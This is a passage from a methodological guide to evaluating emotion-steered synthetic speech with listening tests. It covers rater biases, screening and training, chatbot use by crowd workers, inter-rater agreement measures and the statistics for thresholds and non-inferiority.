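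Varadhan and colleagues then repeated the MUSHRA test without a labelled reference, keeping the human recording among the unlabelled clips. The gap between the best synthesiser and the human voice fell from 13.8 to 2.1 points in Tamil and from 16.5 to 7.6 in Hindi. In Hindi, nearly all of the change came from a lower score for the human recording. In Tamil, the synthesiser's score also rose, by 5.3 points. Listeners in the standard test may have given the human recording top marks because they recognised it as a copy of the labelled reference.

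The Hindi test used a muffled copy of the human recording as its anchor, a clip meant to sound mediocre. The anchor outscored all three synthesisers, presumably because it kept the reference's melody and timing. Emotional steering changes both, so a muffled neutral clip could outscore a clean sad one when the reference is neutral.

Leaving the reference unlabelled reduces this bias but can make ratings less reliable. A post in *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference* quotes a study of in-ear hearing devices in which listeners rated more consistently, and told clips apart better, when they had a reference.

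### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when liking or disliking one quality of something changes how a person rates another. *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking*, a study of tortilla chips, describes it as a common error among untrained tasters. Someone who likes a chip's colour may also rate the chip as crunchier. A listener who enjoys a warm, cheerful voice may call it natural despite a slurred word. Disliking gloomy voices may also lead a listener to call a flawless sad voice unnatural.

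The paired test by Huo and colleagues included 15 pairs of human recordings, each with the same person speaking the same sentence sadly and neutrally at equal loudness. Listeners gave the sad recordings only 22% of the votes for better naturalness and quality. No synthesiser or steering was involved, so a steered sad voice that gets 22% of the votes against its unsteered baseline may be undamaged.

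Liking may not be the whole explanation. If listeners rewarded pleasant emotions, happy recordings should have beaten neutral ones, but they got 41% of the votes, although this difference wasn't statistically clear. Listeners may instead regard neutral reading as the standard for good speech. The instructions also said that some clips might be synthetic, and slow, flat speech is easy to mistake for a machine's. Fifteen pairs of acted recordings are too few to separate these explanations.

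A much larger experiment shows how much the wording of the question can help. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, 320 people rated recordings of American and Japanese speakers reading English. Like a steered emotion, an accent is an intended feature that listeners may mistake for a fault. The experiment also included recordings that were deliberately damaged slightly, using software that took the voice apart and rebuilt it. Separate groups of raters answered four versions of the question. In the table, the accent penalty is how much lower the Japanese speakers scored than the American ones, and the processing loss is how much the accented speech's score fell when WORLD, the most damaging program, rebuilt it. Both are in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

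| Raters judged how … it sounds | Accent penalty, English raters | Accent penalty, Japanese raters | Processing loss, English raters | Processing loss, Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 1.53 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| human-like | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| natural as native speech | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| natural as non-native speech | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Asking about human-likeness suits a steering test because it reduced the accent penalty and increased the penalty for real damage. Asking how natural the voice sounded "as non-native speech" reduced the accent penalty by a similar amount, but Japanese raters barely marked down the damaged clips. This supports the earlier warning about asking how natural a voice sounds "for a sad person". The averages have margins of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.15 points for the accented speech and 0.2 to 0.3 for the American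 speech, so the smaller contrasts in the table are uncertain. Even with the best wording, English raters gave accented human speech about a point less than American speech.

Asking raters separately how much they like the output may also help. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, listeners chose synthetic voices over human actors in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more human, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. People can evidently prefer a voice they find less human, so the halo effect doesn't completely prevent them from separating the two judgments.

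Damage can also lower the score for the target effect. *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora* (2025) describes software that makes a voice more or less likable. In a test with 100 people, the less likable versions generally lost to the normal ones, but the more likable versions had little advantage. The paper suggests that the more likable versions may have sounded less natural. A developer who sees such a result might increase the steering strength when the problem is that it is already too high.

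### Dumping

Dumping occurs when raters notice a change but have no scale for it, so they record it on a scale they do have. *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* warns that people may perceive differences between samples that the available attributes can't express. Someone who smells vanilla in a drink but can rate only its sweetness may call it sweeter. Similarly, a listener who can rate only a voice's naturalness may lower that rating to record that the voice has become sad and slow.

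Hermes, Brookes and Hummersone (2015), in *The Influence of Dumping Bias on Timbral Clarity Ratings*, had listeners rate the clarity of sounds, either on its own or together with warmth, fullness and brightness. When clarity was the only scale, the middle half of the ratings covered a range up to 20% wider. This is evidence of extra noise, not of a shift in the average. Hermes and colleagues name dumping, where listeners express a difference they have no scale for on the scale they do have, only as a potential cause. Dumping could do more harm in a steering test. Listeners might disagree about whether a brighter sound is clearer, so their errors would partly cancel, but if most of them treat sadness as a fault, the errors will add up and lower the steered voice's average rating.

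The separate scales described earlier should also reduce dumping, provided they cover everything the steering is expected to change. Hermes and colleagues found that the extra ratings can come before the main rating or at the same time. For the sad voice, listeners could rate sadness and speed first, then naturalness. The questions should be narrow, as in the rating guide that Bamgbose and colleagues used, which has separate items for whether the type of emotion suits the words, whether the delivery is expressive enough and whether the tempo is right.

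Varadhan and colleagues extended this idea with a detailed scoresheet. Raters counted six kinds of fault, such as mispronunciations and skipped words, and rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100. A formula combined the results into one score. The standard deviation of the scores was 43% lower in Hindi and 53% lower in Tamil than in the ordinary MUSHRA test.

Part of that fall may come from the formula compressing all the scores, which wouldn't make the test more sensitive. In Tamil, the gap between the human voice and the weakest synthesiser also shrank, from 20.2 to 12.3 points. In Hindi it hardly changed, from 20.0 to 18.1, so the lower spread there seems to be a real gain. The formula's weights are a matter of judgement, and the test takes longer.

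Extra scales can also bias ratings. The tortilla chip study cites research in which asking whether a food's attributes were "just about right" changed how much people said they liked it. A question about hoarseness may likewise make listeners search for hoarseness and then rate the whole voice lower. Raters can also still dump changes the tester didn't foresee onto the scales provided, so they need the comment box recommended earlier as well.

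A tester can estimate how much of an apparent loss comes from dumping by splitting the panel. One half rates only naturalness, and the other half rates sadness and speed first. Adding human recordings in both tones gives an estimate of the halo effect as well. The figures here are invented:

| Clip | Naturalness rated alone | Naturalness rated after sadness and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human, neutral | 4.6 | 4.6 |
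| Human, sad | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Unsteered voice | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Steered sad voice | 3.4 | 3.8 |

With one scale, the steered voice seems to lose 0.8 points. With the extra scales it loses 0.4, so about half of the apparent damage came from raters recording sadness on the only scale they had. Even with the extra scales, the human voice still loses 0.3 points when it sounds sad, though nothing is wrong with it. Subtracting that leaves about 0.1 points of damage from steering, which a normal-sized panel couldn't distinguish from zero.

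The subtraction assumes that listeners treat acted and synthetic sadness alike, that both are equally strong, and that the acting is convincing. In the evaluation of *DAVID*, software that changes the emotion in a person's voice, listeners judged a quarter to a third of the human emotional recordings less natural than the happy and sad voices the software produced. If the sad acting is poor, the human voice's rating drops too much and the subtraction hides real damage. The tester should therefore use several actors and check their recordings in a pilot.

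## Recruiting raters and measuring their agreement

A sound engineer may hear a faint metallic ring in a steered voice that most customers would not notice. Trained listeners are therefore better for detecting damage from steering, and ordinary users are better for finding out whether that damage matters.

### Trained listeners or ordinary users

ITU (2019) always prefers expert listeners in BS.1284, its general standard for listening tests. It acknowledges that experts may be too critical to represent the public, but argues that people who hear the same faults for long enough become experts themselves. That is a good argument for a navigation voice that someone hears every day, but a weaker one for a recorded message that most callers hear once.

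De la Prida, Larrosa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for Homogeneous and Standardized Methodologies for Perceptual Testing*, also list several kinds of expertise, namely sensitive hearing, knowledge of acoustics, musical background and recording experience, and note that their relevance depends on the task. The stereo tests by Wu and colleagues used music production students with ear training and an average age of 21. Such a panel would probably catch clicks and noise in a steered voice, but musical training doesn't teach which word in a sentence should be stressed. Linguists, like the three in the study by Bamgbose and colleagues, are better at judging stress. A panel of young students is also a poor guide to how well older people would understand slurred speech.

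Trained listeners are scarce, so many researchers recruit through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), websites that pay people for short online tasks. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, gave the same test of four speech codecs to in-house experts and to workers on both sites. All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order. The average ratings for each clip correlated with the experts' averages at 0.95 on Prolific and about 0.9 on MTurk. Repeat tests several months later gave almost the same results on each site.

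More ratings per clip made up for the crowd's lack of training. Results became stable at about 15 ratings per clip on Prolific and 25 on MTurk, while the in-house test used four to six. MTurk workers also bunched their scores near the top of the scale. The codecs differed enough for all the groups to rank them alike, so the study doesn't show that a crowd would notice slight hoarseness. A developer can use both kinds of rater. In the pilot, a few trained listeners can find the faults and the steering strength at which they begin, and users can then rate the remaining versions.

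### Hearing, headphones and language

Lechler and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a success rate above 97%. On Prolific, they also required English as a first language and no reported hearing difficulties. Workers then heard six sets of three digits spoken in noise and had to recognise enough of them to continue. The test checks workers' equipment and surroundings as well as their hearing, so someone in a loud café will probably fail too.

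The workers also reported which listening device they were using, but people don't always answer such questions truthfully. A short test can check for headphones by asking the listener to pick the quietest of three tones. One tone is quieter than the others, and another has its waveform inverted in one of the two stereo channels. Over loudspeakers, the two channels of the inverted tone partly cancel in the air, so the listener mistakenly picks it as the quietest. Headphones prevent this cancellation because each ear hears only one channel.

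Strict screening of raters is useful when looking for small faults, but it can exclude people whom a user test should represent. If a steered voice will read out station announcements, many passengers will hear it over loudspeakers, and some will have poor hearing. A panel that excludes people with poor hearing would miss the damage that affects them most.

Whether raters need to be native speakers depends on the kind of damage. Lechler and colleagues cite a study in which people rated codec faults about equally in their own language and in a foreign one. But steering often affects rhythm and stress, and *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* cites earlier findings that native listeners are more sensitive to unnatural prosody in synthetic speech. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a protocol for testing synthetic Pashto speech, therefore sensibly requires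 native speakers as raters. It also includes language-control clips, presumably to identify raters who don't know the language, and excludes those clips from the averages.

### Training on examples of damage

Studies vary widely in how much they train raters. Wu and colleagues gave their students six training sessions with difficult material that did not appear in the test. Varadhan and colleagues held demonstration calls and had each rater practise on five clips and ask questions. Lechler and colleagues used a single practice page, where workers had three attempts to rate the clean reference highest and the anchor lowest, with feedback after each mistake.

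Practice reduces the contraction bias described earlier and gives raters a shared understanding of words such as "natural", which de la Prida and colleagues consider essential. For a voice steered to sound sad, the practice set could contain a clean neutral clip, a well-acted sad clip and a sad clip with slurred words. The feedback would explain that only the slurred clip is faulty.

Training can also create expectations, as may have happened to the listeners who learned about "anchors" in the experiment described earlier. The practice clips should therefore use different sentences and voices from the test. Ordinary users should get less training than experts, because someone who has just learned to listen for breathlessness no longer hears the voice as a customer would.

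### Attention checks and rules for excluding raters

Attention checks are items that anyone who is listening should get right. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, each set of clips included two in which software had made the pitch constant. The researchers kept only listeners who rated both clips 1 or 2 out of 5.

That check would be risky in a test of a sad voice. Sad speech tends to vary little in pitch, so raters who dislike monotony would be more likely to pass the check, and they might then mark the steered voice down for sounding sad. A clip with half its words garbled is safer, as is a voice that says "please choose two".

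Hidden repeats are clips that each rater hears twice, well apart, without being told. They show whether a rater's scores are consistent. A rater who gives every clip a 3 is perfectly consistent, so BS.2300 (ITU, 2014), a report on screening listeners, also requires discrimination, the ability to tell different clips apart. A rater can pass both checks and still disagree with everyone else.

Testers should set the rules for excluding raters before seeing any ratings. Otherwise, a developer who finds that three people hated the steered voice can easily think of a reason to drop them. The 1997 edition of BS.1116 warns that careless rejection can bias the result, and the ITU asks testers to report the criterion they used. Ideally, they should also publish the results with and without the excluded raters.

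Standard rules for excluding raters can distort the results of a steering test. MUSHRA excludes anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items. When Varadhan and colleagues varied that threshold, stricter thresholds lowered the synthesisers' scores and raised the human recording's, but left the ranking of the synthesisers unchanged. The rule seems to favour raters who reward similarity to the reference. If the reference were a neutral reading, the rule could favour raters who treat sadness in the steered speech as a fault.

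Lechler and colleagues used a milder rule, excluding workers who, on more than 20% of the pages, either rated the anchor above the hidden reference or gave all the other clips the same score. The first condition works well for steering if the anchor is badly garbled. The second could exclude honest listeners, because someone who hears no damage has good reason to give the steered and unsteered clips equal scores.

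The safest criteria for excluding raters are their responses to control clips and whether they did the work. *ParsVoice* (2025), which includes a listening test of synthetic Persian speech, kept only the 22 of 42 volunteers who had rated at least ten clips. This removed almost half of the volunteers but only about 5% of the ratings, and it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the voice.

### Chatbots among the raters

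People who rate steered text can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, and 44 of them had noticed answers from language models. They also cite estimates that 30% to 40% of workers use such models for writing tasks. These figures are about written answers, so they apply more to raters' comments than to their ratings.

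The best direct evidence suggests that the problem is rarer than such figures imply. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or shaped answers in only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once. A large share of people can therefore account for a small share of the data, which explains much of the gap between the estimates. The problem is not confined to writing, since about half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

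The true share may be higher because Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers who had donated their histories also used another AI service more than once a month. They also found more AI assistance in longer tasks, which is a concern for studies that ask people to read many passages.

Software that completes whole studies by itself is a separate threat. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks meant to detect bots and careless people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the danger. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Sehgal and colleagues also cite a low estimate, with these agents making up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

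Measures of agreement are unlikely to reveal that raters cheated by consulting a chatbot. If several raters use the same one, their answers will probably be steady and similar, which raises agreement. Researchers often warn raters against using chatbots, but Velutharambath and colleagues note that warnings may give people the idea. Workers also risked little money, since researchers approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions that broke a confirmed ban and had a payment decision. Vetting workers across many studies looks more promising, because 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. For a small study of steered text, the simplest protection is to have raters read it in a supervised room.

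### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is how consistently a rater scores the same clips twice. If someone rates four clips 4, 2, 5 and 3, and later rates them 4, 3, 5 and 3, the ratings differ by 0.25 points on average. This captures the noise in one person's ratings, but not whether other people hear the same thing.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between clips with the differences between raters. It divides the variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, into three parts. C is the variance between the clips' true averages. R comes from some raters being harsher than others. E is everything else, including personal taste and momentary lapses. Then

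ICC for one rater = C / (C + R + E)

ICC for the mean of k raters = C / (C + (R + E)/k)

The first formula estimates how well one person's ratings separate the clips. The second estimates how well a panel's average ratings separate them, and it divides by k because independent errors partly cancel in an average. A variant called the consistency ICC leaves out R. It suits tests in which everyone rates both the steered and the unsteered voice, since a harsh rater lowers both scores equally. The formula has to include R if different people rate the two voices.

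Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing to do with the steering strength α, compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same clip. The expected disagreement is the same average over all pairs of ratings, whichever clips they belong to. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means people disagree more than chance would predict. The measure allows for missing ratings and also works for labels, such as the emotion a listener picks from a list, by counting each pair as either the same or different.

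A small invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Clip | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The listeners agree completely about which clips are better, so the consistency ICC is 1. B always rates one point higher. With C equal to 1 and R equal to 0.5, the ordinary ICC for one rater is 1/1.5, or 0.67. For Krippendorff's alpha, the squared difference within each clip is 1 and the average over all 15 pairs of ratings is 2.2, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.2, or 0.55. Because the same ratings give different values on different measures, "agreement of 0.6" means little unless the study names the measure.

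### Why a reliable average can hide disagreement

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the mean of k raters = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.33, the reliability of the average rating is 3.3/3.97, or about 0.83, for ten raters and 1.65/2.32, or about 0.71, for five. The formula is equivalent to the second ICC formula and assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

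A reliability of 0.83 means that the average ratings from a second panel of ten similar people should correlate at about 0.83 with the first panel's. The people within each panel may still disagree. Suppose that C is 0.5 and that R and E add up to 1, so the reliability of a single rater is 0.33. If the errors follow a bell curve, two people who rate the same clip will differ by about 1.1 points on average, more than a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5. With 100 raters, the reliability of the average rises to 0.98, but two raters still differ by about 1.1 points on average.

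Listeners in *ParsVoice* show the same contrast. About seven people rated each clip.

| Scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman-Brown prediction for seven raters | Reported reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Intelligibility | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Speaker similarity | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The prediction is close to the reported figures, although those come from a different statistical model. Individual raters hardly agreed on whether the synthetic voice resembled the speaker, and even the average of seven raters was unreliable. Testing whether steering has changed the speaker's identity may therefore require more raters than testing naturalness.

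*PashtoTTS-Bench* requires a study to call its average naturalness scores unreliable if Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.5. The Persian naturalness scores would fail even though their average has a reliability of 0.82, because the threshold applies to individual ratings. A better rule would set a minimum reliability for the average. The number of raters a study needs also depends on how small a loss it has to detect.

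### When all the samples are equally good

Both the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha fall when the clips become more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. In the example with C at 0.5, removing the worst clips might lower C to 0.05. The single-rater ICC would then fall from 0.33 to 0.05, and the ten-rater ICC from 0.83 to 0.33. Adding a few wrecked clips raises both measures, so the tester should exclude anchors and attention checks from the calculation.

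Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, measured agreement between raters using existing data in which 15 people had voted on each pair of clips from four commercial speech systems. When they split the voters at random into two halves, the halves preferred the same clip in only 53% of cases, barely better than chance. The four systems were almost exactly tied, each with 49% to 51% of the votes. In an older collection, where many clips had audible faults, the halves agreed in 81% of cases.

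They also report that 76% of voters agreed with the majority on pairs of commercial clips with a clear winner. Some of that agreement is automatic because the voters themselves make up the majority, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. If 15 people each toss a coin, about 60% of the coins on average will land on the more common side, and the share is higher if one counts only the lopsided results. Comparing separate halves of the panel avoids this problem.

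Low agreement between raters in a steering test may mean that steering did no damage, because raters have little to agree about when the steered and unsteered clips are equally natural. Careless raters would also produce low agreement. Control clips can distinguish the two cases. If the raters reliably mark down garbled clips and give repeated clips similar scores, they were paying attention, and the clips of interest probably differ little.

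### When the disagreement is real

People may also disagree because they hear or care about different things. Suppose that 20 people each rate an unsteered voice 4.5, and steering then puts the stress on the wrong words. The 15 non-native speakers don't notice and still give 4.5, but the five native speakers give 2 (poor). The average falls to 3.9, as it might if all 20 had heard mild damage.

Hidden repeats help distinguish such disagreement from noise. If the difference between a rater's two scores for the same clip has a variance of 0.8, the noise in a single score has half that variance, 0.4. In the example where R and E add up to 1, the other 0.6 comes from lasting differences between people. Some of it is general harshness, which cancels when everyone rates both voices. The rest is steady disagreement about which clips are bad, which averaging will not resolve. Raters who remember their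 first answer will make the noise look too small, so the repeats need to be far apart.

Familiarity is one likely cause. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, English raters penalised a Japanese accent more than Japanese raters did when judging how human a voice sounded. Among the Japanese speakers, a stronger accent also lowered the English raters' scores more consistently. The paper suggests that people who rarely hear an accent may mistake it for a machine's error. Similarly, listeners who don't know how people express grief in a given language might hear a well-steered sad voice as broken.

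A difference between groups of raters can come from the clips rather than from the raters' hearing or taste. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 people rated speech in ten English accents. They gave voices with their own accent an average naturalness score of 3.62, and other voices 3.49. But 19 of the 25 were American, and most of the speech models were trained mainly on American English, so the American voices may have been better. With real recordings, the difference in naturalness was too small to distinguish from chance. To avoid this confusion, every group should rate the same clips.

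In *ParsVoice*, men rated the synthetic voice 3.76 for naturalness and women rated it 3.46. With 11 people in each group, a few harsh raters could account for the difference. In a steering test, such a gap matters only if steering lowers one group's ratings more than the other's.

Testers who expect real disagreement should name the groups in advance, recruit enough people in each and report the loss for each group. If they don't know what divides the raters, they can report how many people gave the steered voice a 1 or a 2 and how many gave the unsteered voice those scores.

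Researchers should also be wary of automatic rules for removing outliers. A common one deletes any score that falls below the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Suppose that eight people give a steered voice a 5, nine give it a 4, and three who are sensitive to misplaced stress give it a 2. The middle half runs from 4 to 5, so the rule deletes scores below 2.5, which removes all three ratings from the people who heard the damage.

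## Sizing the study and analysing the results

The calculations that follow use one invented example with made-up figures. A developer steers a helpline's synthetic voice towards calm, at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The developer wants to know when callers start to notice a change, how much naturalness the voice loses at each strength, and whether that loss is small enough to accept.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

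One listener does 16 ABX trials at strength 2 and matches X correctly in 12 of them. Someone who only guesses is equally likely to produce any of the 65,536 possible sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 2,517 contain at least 12 right answers, so a guesser does this well with a probability of 0.038. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so 12 is a pass. A score of 11 is a fail, because a guesser gets at least 11 right with a probability of 0.105.

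Very short tests are almost useless, because in six trials only a perfect score is significant. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on saving computation in speech synthesis, includes a pilot in which the author did six ABX trials at each of five increasingly drastic settings. The scores were 5, 1, 2, 5 and 4. The 95% interval for a score of five out of six runs from 44% to 97% correct, and the paper rightly concludes that the pilot is too small to show which settings are inaudible.

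Even with 16 trials, a listener who can hear the difference may well fail the test. Suppose the listener hears it in half the trials and guesses in the others, which gives 75% correct on average. The chance of getting at least 12 right is then only 63%. This is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Adding a few trials may not help. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, works out the same case for 20 trials, where the pass mark is 15 and the power is 62%. Power generally rises with more trials, but it can dip along the way because the pass mark has to be a whole number, so testers should calculate power for the exact number of trials they plan.

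The correction for guessing converts the share of correct answers, c, into the share of trials in which the listener heard the difference. If g is the share a guesser gets right, then

share heard = (c − g) / (1 − g)

For 12 out of 16, this is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 50%, but the estimate is very rough. The 95% interval for c runs from 48% to 93%, so the share heard could be anywhere from zero to about 85%. The interval includes guessing (50%) even though the test was significant, because the interval allows for error in both directions, while the test counts only high scores as evidence against guessing.

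A percentage of correct answers also depends on the test format. Psychologists therefore often use d-prime (d′), which measures how far apart two versions sound. A clip leaves a slightly different impression each time someone hears it, so the impressions of each version form a bell curve. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it is zero if the versions sound the same. If listeners decide whether X sounds closer to A or to B, then

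c = Φ(d′/√2)·Φ(d′/√6) + Φ(−d′/√2)·Φ(−d′/√6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A score of 75% gives a d′ of about 2.0. Knoblauch, in *d' for ABX Paradigm*, also offers a version for listeners who treat the three clips as separate pieces of evidence. It gives about 1.8 for the same score, so a study should say which version it used.

ABX is an insensitive test. At a d′ of 1, a listener is right 76% of the time when asked which of two clips sounds less natural, but only 58% of the time in ABX. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study needs about 20 trials with the direct question and more than 200 with ABX. Christensen explains that people can use a more effective strategy when they know which quality to judge.

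### The strength at which half the listeners notice

Twenty listeners now do 16 ABX trials at each strength:

| Strength | Correct | Heard, after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% |

The 50% point lies between strengths 1 and 2. To find it, the developer fits an S-shaped curve that starts at 50% correct:

c = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−k(α − t)))

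Here k sets the steepness and t is the threshold, where 75% of answers are correct. The best fit has a threshold of about 1.8.

One careless mistake can distort such a curve. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who does 50 trials at the easiest level of a visual test, blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. This error cuts the slope of the fitted curve almost in half, because a curve that ends at 100% allows no mistakes on easy trials. The remedy is to let the curve level off anywhere from 94% to 100%.

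A corrected score of 50% on the pooled answers could mean that every listener hears the change half the time, or that half the listeners always hear it and the others never do. The threshold for pooled answers is therefore not quite the strength at which half the listeners notice. Separate results for each listener can distinguish these cases. *On the relevance of acoustic measurements for creating realistic virtual acoustic environments* (2023) compared recordings of a real room with simulations of it, using nine listeners who each completed up to 25 ABX trials per simulation. Two listeners reliably told one of the better simulations from the real room, while the other seven did not. If all nine had been guessing, two or more would have passed at most 7% of the time, so a few people probably did hear a difference.

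The developer can estimate a threshold for each listener and take the median, but 16 trials per strength give very noisy individual curves. A mixed model, explained below, fits all the listeners' curves together. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012) found in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level* that this approach has more statistical power than fitting each person separately.

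### A curve of damage against strength

The threshold shows the strength at which steering becomes audible, but the audible change could be calm, damage or both. To measure the damage, 48 other listeners rate the naturalness of the same 20 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The clips cover every steering strength and are mixed with unsteered ones.

| Strength | Average naturalness | Loss |
|---|---|---|
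| 0 | 4.30 | – |
| 1 | 4.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 0.96 |

The curve loss = 0.015·α³ fits these figures closely. If the developer tolerates a loss of 0.3 points, the largest acceptable strength is the cube root of 0.3/0.015, or about 2.7.

That estimate needs an interval, which the developer can get by bootstrapping. A program draws 48 listeners and 20 sentences at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed, then refits the curve and records the new limit. It does this thousands of times. Wichmann and Hill use bootstrapping to get intervals for thresholds in *The Psychometric Function II*. A formula is quicker, but R-universe's *Statistical Tools for the Analysis of Psychophysical Data*, the manual of a software package, warns that it can give inaccurate estimates of the uncertainty.

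Suppose that 90% of the bootstrapped limits lie between 2.4 and 3.1. The developer should then use 2.4 as the limit, because at 2.7 the true loss is about as likely to be above 0.3 as below it. Since the detection threshold was 1.8, the useful strengths seem to run from about 1.8 to 2.4, but separate ratings would have to confirm that the change people hear in that range is calmness.

The interval is also valid only if the curve has the right shape. Damage can appear suddenly. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the word error rate jumped between strengths of 2 and 2.5. A smooth curve through widely spaced strengths would hide such a jump, so the developer should test a strength of 2.4 before using it. The curve also can't show an improvement, even though weak steering sometimes makes a voice sound more natural.

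### Why 960 comparisons are not 960 opinions

At each strength, 48 listeners each rate 20 sentences, which gives 960 comparisons with the unsteered voice. These comparisons are not independent measurements. *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) points out that answers from one person resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. For example, a listener annoyed by calm voices will give the steered voice lower ratings on all 20 sentences. Similarly, if steering garbles one sentence, all 48 listeners will mark it down.

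Suppose that single comparisons have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If all 960 are treated as independent, the standard error of the average loss is 1.1/√960, or about 0.035. But if each listener's average loss is the unit, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√48, or about 0.072. The loss also varies between sentences. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, it contributes a standard error of 0.3/√20, or about 0.067. The combined standard error is √(0.072² + 0.067²), or about 0.10, almost three times the figure that assumes independence.

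At strength 2, the average loss was 0.12 and the correct 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.31, so the true loss could be zero or slightly above the tolerated limit. The naive interval, from 0.05 to 0.19, is too narrow and seems to show that steering does damage.

A mixed-effects model does this calculation for all the strengths at once. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for the strength + listener's harshness + sentence's difficulty + listener's own reaction to steering + sentence's own reaction to steering + noise

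The averages for the strengths, which the study is designed to estimate, are fixed effects. The listener and sentence terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats the 48 listeners and 20 sentences as samples from many possible ones. Its margins of error therefore also apply to new listeners and sentences.

Many studies use a statistical model with terms only for rater harshness and item difficulty. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used these two terms to analyse 660 ratings of software that adjusts sound on request, and they accounted for about 40% of the variance that the model divided up. But everyone in that study rated both versions, so differences in harshness would have largely cancelled out. The more serious risk is that raters differ in how they react to the change being tested. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference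 Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* handled this better by including a term for each listener's own view of each speech system.

The larger model sometimes fails because the data can't support so many terms. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) tried to include individual reactions and had to leave them out for this reason. A simple fallback is to calculate the average loss for each listener and analyse those 48 numbers, then do the same for each of the 20 sentences. If either analysis leaves the result in doubt, the study should report that.

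In ratings from 1 to 5, the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* therefore recommends tests that use only the order of the scores, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The results will still look more certain than they are if the developer treats all 960 comparisons as independent.

### Showing that a loss is small

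Developers often want to report that steering did no harm, and they usually cite a test that found no significant difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this inference as a common error. Suppose only six people had rated the calm voice and its true loss was 0.3 points. With the same spread of 0.5 between listeners, the test would miss the loss more than three times in four, so a developer could make a clean result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

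A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as a margin Δ, which the data must rule out. The developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the average loss, and the voice passes if the result is below Δ. A voice whose true loss equals Δ has a 5% chance of passing.

With a margin of 0.3, strength 2 passes, because 0.12 + 1.645 × 0.10 is about 0.28. This is lower than the 0.31 at the top of the earlier interval because the test is one-sided. Strength 3 fails, with an average loss of 0.40.

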